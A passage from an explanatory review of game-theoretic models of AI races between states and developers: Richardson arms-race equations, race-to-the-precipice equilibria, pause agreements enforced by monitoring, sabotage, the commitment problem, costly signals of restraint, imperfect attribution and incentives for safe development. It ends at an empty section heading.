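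Advocates of enforcement hope the threat will also have a third effect, making the forbidden capability more of a burden to hold and so raising *a*. If a threat raises *g* from 1 to 2 but also raises *a* from 0.3 to 0.4, the arsenals settle at 10, the same level as without the threat. If it also raises *k* to 0.4, they grow by 2 units every period without end. Even when the race is stable, arsenals can become large if *k* is only just below *a*. With *a* = 0.3, *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.29, they settle at 100.

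An unstable pair of states can also disarm. Suppose *k* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.3, but goodwill makes *g* equal to −1. The arsenals grow if both start above 10 and shrink towards zero if both start below it. Nervous states might therefore benefit a great deal from an early agreement that keeps both below such a threshold.

The states in Richardson's model react mechanically and cannot foresee where the race is going, make a bargain or decide to attack. Richardson acknowledged this, describing the equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. The evidence for the equations is also poor. They matched the military budgets of Europe's two alliances before 1914 very closely, but Richardson had only a handful of annual figures. Researchers who tried to fit them to American and Soviet spending in the Cold War often found little sign of the predicted reactions, and a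 country's own previous budget could predict its spending better than its rival's arms did. Testing the equations on cyber capabilities would be even harder because states hide them. The equations help separate the possible effects of a threat, but they can't predict how large those effects will be.

### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaced mechanical reactions with choices. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At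 *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The risk of disaster at this equilibrium depends on what the teams know. The table shows results from their formulas for some example values.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
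|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how far ahead it is and cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own to overtake. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader keeps hardly any precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. More enmity raises the risk, and so does a smaller *µ*, because cutting precautions then has more effect on who wins.

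Information in this model shows teams how close a rival is, which differs from showing whether the rival has kept to a limit. The teams cannot make a promise that depends on what they see, so information only helps them judge how recklessly to race. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the visibility that both supporters and critics of MAIM want. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust this would need.

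The danger also depends on whether the information shows that the race is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, since states may instead learn that they are far apart and compete less. This can happen even in the earlier model, where the leader in the table's first row has a one-in-four chance of being far enough ahead to take full precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory more.

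The degree of hostility also affects how the lagging state behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a model in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A threat that deepens hostility may therefore weaken the laggard's restraint as well as the leader's.

### Accelerating while the rival holds steady

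In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two identical countries will speed up. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI first. It receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

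A country whose rival stays at the baseline expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if it does the same, and (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* if it accelerates. Accelerating is therefore better when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the outcome depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16.

| What the two countries do | This country's payoff if *c* = 10 | This country's payoff if *c* = 20 |
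|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 56 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but when both accelerate, each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. When *c* is 20, they face a coordination game, in which each country does best to match its rival, so either mutual restraint or a race can last.

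The case for racing depends heavily on *A* − *B*, the gap between first and second place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is much less frightening if AI gives the winner no decisive strategic advantage. If second place is worth 60 instead of 20, the left side of the inequality falls to 8, and even a shared cost of 10 makes restraint stable.

Repeating the game might help or hurt. In a version by Abraham and colleagues, each round passes without AGI with probability *p*, and countries meanwhile earn returns from ordinary AI. Two countries that each fix their pace in advance can hold to the baseline if

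((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

where *C* is the interim return when both hold to the baseline, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With the payoffs above and *c* = 10, the second bracket is 6. If *p* is 0.9, *C* has to exceed *F* by only about 0.67. If *p* is 0.5, it has to exceed it by 6. This is demanding, because a country that accelerates might well earn more from AI in the meantime, which would make *F* larger than *C*.

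Countries that can react to each other can also hold to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This is deterrence by punishment, with a faster race as the punishment. It works best when AGI looks distant and a lasting race would leave both countries worse off than lasting restraint would. If AGI could arrive next year, the punishment may come too late to matter, and it increases the danger to everyone.

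### When catastrophe drops out of the decision

In the RAND model, a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible. Tan (2026), a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that shared danger does not make restraint possible once a race has begun. In his model, players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins everyone.

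In a simplified version, let *V* be the value of deploying first, *S* what is left for the loser, *r* the chance that the first system causes a catastrophe, and *D* the harm this does to each player. Deploying first is worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*. If the rival is about to deploy an equally risky system, waiting is worth (1 − *r*)*S* − *rD*. The difference is (1 − *r*)(*V* − *S*), which does not depend on *D*. With *V* = 100, *S* = 0, *r* = 0.5 and *D* = 1,000, deploying is worth −450 and waiting is worth −500. Both players would rather nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but each deploys if it expects the other to.

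Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows as *D* grows, because a worse catastrophe makes more deployments not worth their risk without preventing any of them. He also expects smaller disasters not to work as warnings, because the prize would still be there to win. According to a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the same idea applies to the US and Chinese governments, which each know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

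The same cancellation already appears in the RAND report's table. Once the rival accelerates, accelerating in reply gains 16 whether *c* is 10 or 20. Tan attributes the difference between the two papers to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries deciding whether to begin a race, whereas Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default.

The result depends mainly on this default. If the rival deploys with probability *m* when the first player waits, waiting is worth −500*m*, and deploying, at −450, is better only if *m* is above 0.9. The catastrophe drops out of the comparison only if the rival is certain to deploy and would be no more careful with nobody chasing it. A warning disaster could therefore matter if it made each side think the other might stop.

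Tan's remedies are more relevant to deterrence than his pessimism suggests. One is to share the prize, which raises *S*. The other is private liability, a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys and so, unlike the shared catastrophe, does not cancel out. In the example, a certain penalty of more than 50 would stop a player whom a shared loss of 1,000 does not. Tan puts the liability needed to close the suicide region entirely at 2*D*, the harm to both players combined. A credible threat against the deploying state could have the same effect as private liability.

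But a penalty is hard to enforce against a state that has just gained a decisive advantage, and impossible to enforce after extinction. Tan accepts that enforcement is a problem after an existential disaster but thinks liability would still deter players beforehand, because they cannot know how bad a failure would be. This seems optimistic, since a government confident of winning would expect nobody to be able to enforce the penalty. A threat that can be carried out before deployment, most obviously sabotage, avoids this problem.

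### Sabotage as an ordinary move

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games in which sabotage is an option. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium the countries sabotage each other.

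Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose that each country would gain 10 if left alone, and that sabotage reduces the victim's payoff by 6 and raises the saboteur's by 2. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 12 instead of 10. If the rival is also a saboteur, the country gets 6 by sabotaging and 4 by abstaining. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 instead of the 10 they would get if neither did.

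Hendrycks and colleagues hope that sabotage will remain an unused threat. In Root's opening game, however, sabotage is worthwhile whatever the other country does. Good behaviour therefore brings no protection, and the prospect of punishment restrains nobody, as with Schelling's children.

Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The finding on repetition appears to conflict with the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, who show that repeated play can support restraint. But their result requires an uncertain end date and worthwhile returns in the meantime. If both countries know exactly how many rounds remain, they accelerate in all of them, because they have no future cooperation to protect in the last round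 and therefore none in the round before it. A weapon that could end the contest suddenly also makes future rounds worth less, which may be why repetition does not help in Root's case.

Root finds a stronger case for cooperation only after including risks that accumulate and fall on both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems with the wrong goals. These risks could make it worthwhile to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. In the invented example, suppose that any sabotage also does 3 units of harm to each country, perhaps because frightened developers cut corners. Attacking a peaceful rival now yields 9, less than the 10 from staying peaceful, so peace can last. But peace isn't certain, because mutual sabotage can last too, since a country under attack gets 3 by retaliating and 1 by abstaining.

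In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the effect of pre-emption. They argue that a state which falls behind might attack its rival's project or steal from it to keep up, and that this danger of conflict makes mutual restraint the best policy for everyone. They treat the risk of attack as a reason not to race, whereas Root treats the opportunity to attack as an advantage that each side may want to use first. The same stock of cyber weapons could encourage a rival to hold back or to strike first, depending on how far that rival trusts the assurance that comes with it.

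### The order of the payoffs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the assumption behind much of the talk of an unavoidable race. Its two players can build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. Winning with a controllable AI is worth *V*, losing to one is equally bad, and a loss of control costs each player *D*. If *r* is the chance of losing control, a player who builds while the other pauses expects (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*. This is worse than pausing when

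*r* > *V*/(*V* + *D*)

When the risk of catastrophe is below that value, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate, but only if the other does too. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game changes at a risk of 10 per cent. The essay uses this to answer a commentator who claimed that restraint made sense only if the risk was well above 50 per cent. A threshold that high would require catastrophe to be less bad than victory is good.

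The value of losing does not affect the switching point, because a player deciding whether to betray a rival that has paused is in no danger of losing the race. The fear of losing matters when a player doubts that the rival will pause. In the essay's model, pausing is worthwhile only if a player's confidence that the rival will pause exceeds (1 − *r*)*V*/(*rD*). With *D* nine times *V*, the required confidence is 44 per cent at a 20 per cent risk but 81 per cent at a 12 per cent risk, so a race that is no longer a prisoner's dilemma can still be very hard to leave.

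The essay's title is too confident, because the essay shows that the game depends on what the players believe. A reader objected that a leader might value victory more than the essay assumes, for example because superintelligence could postpone the leader's death from ageing. The author replied that company executives might think this way but doubted that government officials do. Neither had much evidence, and which of them is right could determine whether the model predicts a build-up between two rivals.

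Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar case with unequal rivals. In their preprint, a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses runs none but gives up speed. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *C* is the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win, *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 to 1, and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both pause. A racing state's safety level, *s*, is 0.85. *B* is the boost from racing alone, equal to (1 − *s*) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty.

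For evenly matched rivals with *W* = 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, below which racing is the only stable outcome. A companion formula gives a higher threshold of about 8.9, above which each state would pause even if the other raced. Between the two, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners does less to secure victory. Reducing *W* to 0.7 with uncertainty at 0.1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

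A clear lead can make a moratorium harder. If one state would win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, it has little reason to cut corners, but its rival has an incentive to race unless catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is only twice as bad, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and a threat aimed only at the laggard might help most here.

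The model's numbers depend on some generous assumptions. A joint pause still ends with one state winning safely, so both sides keep a chance at the prize, whereas in the philosophy teacher's essay a pause brings no prize at all. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and lowering it to 5 per cent raises the lower threshold for evenly matched rivals from 1.6 to about 2.9. Two of the authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The algebra is easy to check, so this affiliation is no reason to dismiss it, but the choice of inputs deserves some scrutiny.

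Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control has spread. They cite the 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. But *C* is a ratio, and it might not rise if the advances that make officials more afraid of AI also make them want it more, as they may.

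In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival will cheat unless cheating leaves it worse off, which a threat of punishment can ensure. In a stag hunt, a rival wants to cooperate if it expects the other side to, so the obstacle is a lack of confidence that the other side will. A threat can supply some of that confidence if each side believes the other has been deterred from racing. But it can also destroy that confidence, because a state that stockpiles ways to disable its rival's data centres looks very much like one that plans to race unopposed.

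## When formal models predict that an agreement holds

A state that wants to hold a rival to a pause in AI development can threaten to restart its own development instead of threatening the rival's data centres. It can carry out that threat at home, without a stockpile of cyber weapons. Whether the threat is enough depends on how soon the state would notice cheating and how much of an advantage a head start would give.

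### A pause enforced by the threat of a race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop research that makes AI more capable and continue safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to test plans like one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause for five years while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months, and each country's payoffs before monitoring costs are:

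| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These numbers assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race.

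With monitoring, the countries agree on an intensity *m*, the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, and each pays 27*m*. A country that cheats needs to stay hidden for *w* months, the response window. The chance that it does so is e^(−*mw*). If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 from continuing to wait. Cheating does not pay as long as

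3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. This is the deterrence bound. There is also a participation bound, because neither country will sign if monitoring costs more than it gains by avoiding a race. That requires 2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

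In this game, monitoring can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. When the window is 12 months, the cheapest monitoring that deters would take about 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, so a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The threat still deters because the cheat would lose 1.5 if the breakout failed and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded. A government might well want better odds, but even if both countries spent everything they gained from cooperating on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

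### Why the window shrinks

The response window gets shorter during the pause even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their computing power every six months. Quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has the same models as one that starts early and must overtake the same frozen leader, but it has many more chips.

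| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than the 6.89 months the agreement needs. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay them. Halving the cost of monitoring halves the necessary window, and cooperation can then last until month 31.8. By that point the pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the necessary window to 13.79 months, but the window is only 12 months at the start, so the agreement never begins. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation fails earlier, after month 10.9.

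Gan takes the growth in computing power as given. If the agreement also froze each side's stock of chips, the window would stop shrinking, but inspectors would also have to verify the freeze. Making compliance more valuable would also help. Gan estimates that requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe under the agreement by about a third. This raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5, without increasing the punishment for cheating.

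The follower in the main example is fairly weak. It owes 81 per cent of its initial progress to ideas that spread from the leader, and it loses this source as it catches up. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement to hold at the baseline cost. If the countries are equal in both capability and computing power, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, and an agreement can hold only if a small lead is worth little. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a lead must equal twelve months' progress at full speed to be decisive, but it cannot start if six months' progress is enough. A pause is therefore hardest to sustain between close rivals, who may also be the most tempted to race.

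### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Racing remains an equilibrium even when the agreement meets both bounds, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. So the model shows that cooperation could hold under certain conditions, but not that governments would choose it.

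For the agreement to hold, a race must also be dangerous enough that both countries want to prevent it, but not so dangerous that neither would carry out the threat to restart it. The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but in the technological scenario Gan uses to calculate the response window, an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less risky, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

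The follower also may not gain much by cheating. Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. Yet in the same scenario, a leader that does nothing for the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The temptation to cheat therefore depends on whether a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for an attack.

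Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so no country is ever punished by mistake and *q* is zero in the condition (*p* − *q*)*L* > *g*. If there were instead a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that restarted the race whatever the countries did, the gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 1.35. Cheating would become no more tempting, because a false alarm would spoil a breakout as well as a pause. But the countries would pay for less monitoring, the necessary window would rise to 7.66 months, and the agreement would fail at around month 16. The monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could matter more to governments than the money.

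A simpler game gives a similar answer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chips had been used for, or block forbidden uses. They also assume that a race resumes once one side detects cheating. Cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first to cheat wins with probability *v* if there is no catastrophe, cheating does not pay when

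*U*(1 − *d*)*v* < 1

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. The same inequality implies that no chance of winning would justify cheating if *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is one-third when *U* is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*, which does not follow from their condition.)

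Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreements look somewhat too stable, since most governments would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They also note that under an agreement that only verifies behaviour, each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so the race could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Chips that enforce the rules themselves would avoid this, but if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rivals' chips would still be locked. Gan treats the growing stock of chips mainly as a reason a pause might end early, but Aarne and Petrie's argument suggests that a long pause could also make the race after it worse.

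### Why a weakening state may attack

Governments in these games can only develop AI or refrain, but a state that expects to be much weaker in future might prefer to attack while it still can. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained that it might do so even if both sides know everything relevant about each other, because a state that is becoming stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later. This is known as the commitment problem.

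Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The weakening state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year. The winner of a war this year takes both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the weakening state. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gives up the whole of this year's prize, peace is worth only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the weakening state, so it attacks.

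Both would do better with a deal that gave the weakening state all of this year's prize and 0.6 of next year's. The weakening state would get 1.6, and the rival would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from war. But next year the rival will be strong enough to keep 0.8. The danger comes from the size and speed of the shift in power. If the weakening state's chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, peace would be worth up to 1.6 to it and it would not need to attack.

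Threatening the rising state more severely does not solve the problem, because that state may not have done anything wrong yet. Its rival fears what it will be able to do later. A pause helps if it prevents the shift, but Gan notes that the visible gap between two paused countries can stay the same while their hidden capacity to break out grows. A government that foresaw the agreement failing after month 18.9, and expected to lose the race that followed, would have a motive to act before then. Gan analyses each review date separately, and governments in the game cannot look ahead in this way.

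### Convincing a rival that it will be safe

If a leader could bind itself not to exploit its advantage, its rivals would have less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it were close to a decisive AI advantage. In the paper's game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a costly signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

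The signal's effect depends on when the leader pays for it and whether keeping its promise reduces the bill.

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending that it can't recover |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base |
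| Reducible cost | Now, but recoverable if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs work badly as signals of restraint. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one, and war would leave each side 20 worse off. A restrained leader will accept a sunk cost of at most 20 to avoid war. An aggressive leader will accept up to 120, because avoiding war also lets it dominate later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for much the same reason.

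Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they penalise a leader that breaks its promise. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader still gains 40 by breaking its promise, but a penalty of at least 100 removes the incentive, so the rival can safely leave the leader alone. Both types of leader send the same signal, so the rival still does not learn whether the leader is aggressive. It only has to believe that the penalty would apply and be large enough. Patell and Guest find a case where the signal does reveal the leader's type, but only if an aggressive leader fears leaving its advantage unused so much that it would rather fight a war early.

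A power with a decisive advantage may escape almost any penalty for breaking an agreement. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. One of Patell and Guest's suggestions is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This punishment would not require missiles or cyber weapons. But the United States might become so rich that losing the chips would matter little, or so strong that it could take them back.

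A promise may also outlast the government that made it. Suppose the rival thinks a restrained leader will turn aggressive and dominate it with probability *z*. If the rival would lose 100 by being dominated, it attacks when 100*z* is greater than 20, that is, when *z* is above 20 per cent. Patell and Guest use this to argue that an otherwise credible signal can fail. However, a large enough penalty would restrain the new government too, so the danger is that the new government values dominance more than avoiding the penalty its predecessor agreed to.

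They also consider ways to make domination impossible rather than just less attractive, such as building AI systems that would refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make these refusals reliable. The United States would also have to convince its rivals that it had no secret systems without the restriction, and that the restricted systems would not help build unrestricted successors.

Signals don't have to remove all doubt, though. A rival may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it. If the rival puts the chances at 70, 70 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous condition holds, the overall risk is about 29 per cent and it attacks. If a signal lowers the last figure to 40 per cent, the overall risk falls to just under 20 per cent and the rival does not attack. Modest reassurance could therefore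 prevent a war when the rival is close to undecided, but would make little difference if it were already convinced it faced an aggressive leader with a decisive advantage.

### When nobody is sure whom to punish

In an agreement between two countries, each has only one other party to suspect. Cyberattacks usually have several possible culprits, and *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that this affects every potential attacker. In the model, one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack a defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. It wants to retaliate against the culprit but suffers a loss if it hits somebody else, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough. Each attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation, the same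 comparison as (*p* − *q*)*L* > *g*.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender has less reason to suspect the others. Suppose two rivals attack equally often, and the evidence points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. When it points to the second rival, the defender can be 80 per cent sure. If the first rival starts to attack four times as often, the defender can be only 50 per cent sure, because more of the attacks that look like the second rival's now come from the first. A defender that requires 75 per cent confidence will stop retaliating against the second rival, which is then free to attack more. Baliga and colleagues cite the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a plausible culprit because of its earlier attacks.

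This means a government can't deter its main adversaries in isolation, because a third party it ignores may provide cover for them. If AI lets many more groups carry out serious attacks, each of them will probably be a less obvious suspect, so threats of retaliation will deter all of them less.

Better detection can make this problem worse. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, correctly identifies another third and mistakes the remainder for Israeli ones. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76 per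 cent probability of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli falls to 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, although Iran detects more attacks than before.

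Better evidence can also weaken deterrence when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators learn that only North Korean hackers use a certain piece of code. Finding the code makes them certain that North Korea is responsible, but when an apparent attack lacks it, they doubt North Korea's responsibility more than they would have before. In the example Baliga and colleagues use, North Korea initially attacks in a quarter of its opportunities. Solving the example with the improved evidence gives a third.

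Governments still have reason to improve their intelligence. Reducing false alarms always helps in this model, and so does detecting more attacks without making it harder to identify the attacker. This suggests judging an AI agreement's inspection system partly by how often it identifies the wrong party. A sensor that reveals secret training runs but cannot show who is behind them might do more harm than good.

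The model also offers some support for building more powerful weapons, because the defender always benefits from gaining a retaliatory weapon more destructive than any it already has. A weaker new weapon can sometimes undermine deterrence. But the attackers in the model cannot respond by building weapons of their own, so the result does not show that a build-up would make anyone safer once rivals react. If the defender can commit itself in advance, it should retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, but may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

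### Sanctions between developers

AI companies can't threaten each other with war, but they can withhold cooperation, refuse to share research or reward competitors that take precautions. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues study such incentives in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021). Developers in their models either take safety precautions or skip them to move faster at the risk of a disaster. The models are evolutionary, so developers tend to copy strategies that earn more instead of working out the best one in advance. A developer can punish an unsafe competitor by slowing it down, but this also slows the developer itself.

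A simplified calculation shows when this might help. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and a prize is worth proportionally more if it arrives sooner. If both developers are safe, each has an even chance of winning, and we set the value of that chance to 1. If both are unsafe, each gets 1.5(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk that a disaster destroys the prize. An unsafe developer racing a safe one is sure to finish first, so it gets 3(1 − *r*), twice what it would get if both were unsafe.

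| Risk of disaster (*r*) | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe competitor | Effect of stopping unsafe development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 | Suppresses useful work |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | Helps both developers |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.6 | Little needed if the other developer is safe |

Sanctions are most useful when *r* is between one-third and two-thirds, where both developers would prefer a safe race but each is tempted to cheat. Below one-third, both gain from speed despite the risk, and punishing speed holds back innovation worth having. These thresholds are based only on the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster would also harm the public, sanctions become worthwhile at a lower *r*.

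Small punishments may achieve little. At a 50 per cent risk, an unsafe developer slowed from 1.5 to 1.2 still finishes first and earns 1.2, more than the 1 it would get by behaving safely. The punishment has to slow it enough to lose the race. If punishing also slows the punisher from 1 to 0.8, the competitor must be slowed to below 0.8. A safe developer might therefore prefer to leave the punishing to somebody else, and if every safe developer does so, nobody punishes.

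Han and colleagues find that punishment can restrain unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several of their scenarios, rewards for safe developers keep development safe and make it faster. Rewards also give a company no new way to hurt its competitors, an advantage that doesn't depend on the models' assumptions. A company that can slow a competitor by calling it unsafe has a commercial reason to do so even if the accusation is false.

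## Wargames and experiments on escalation

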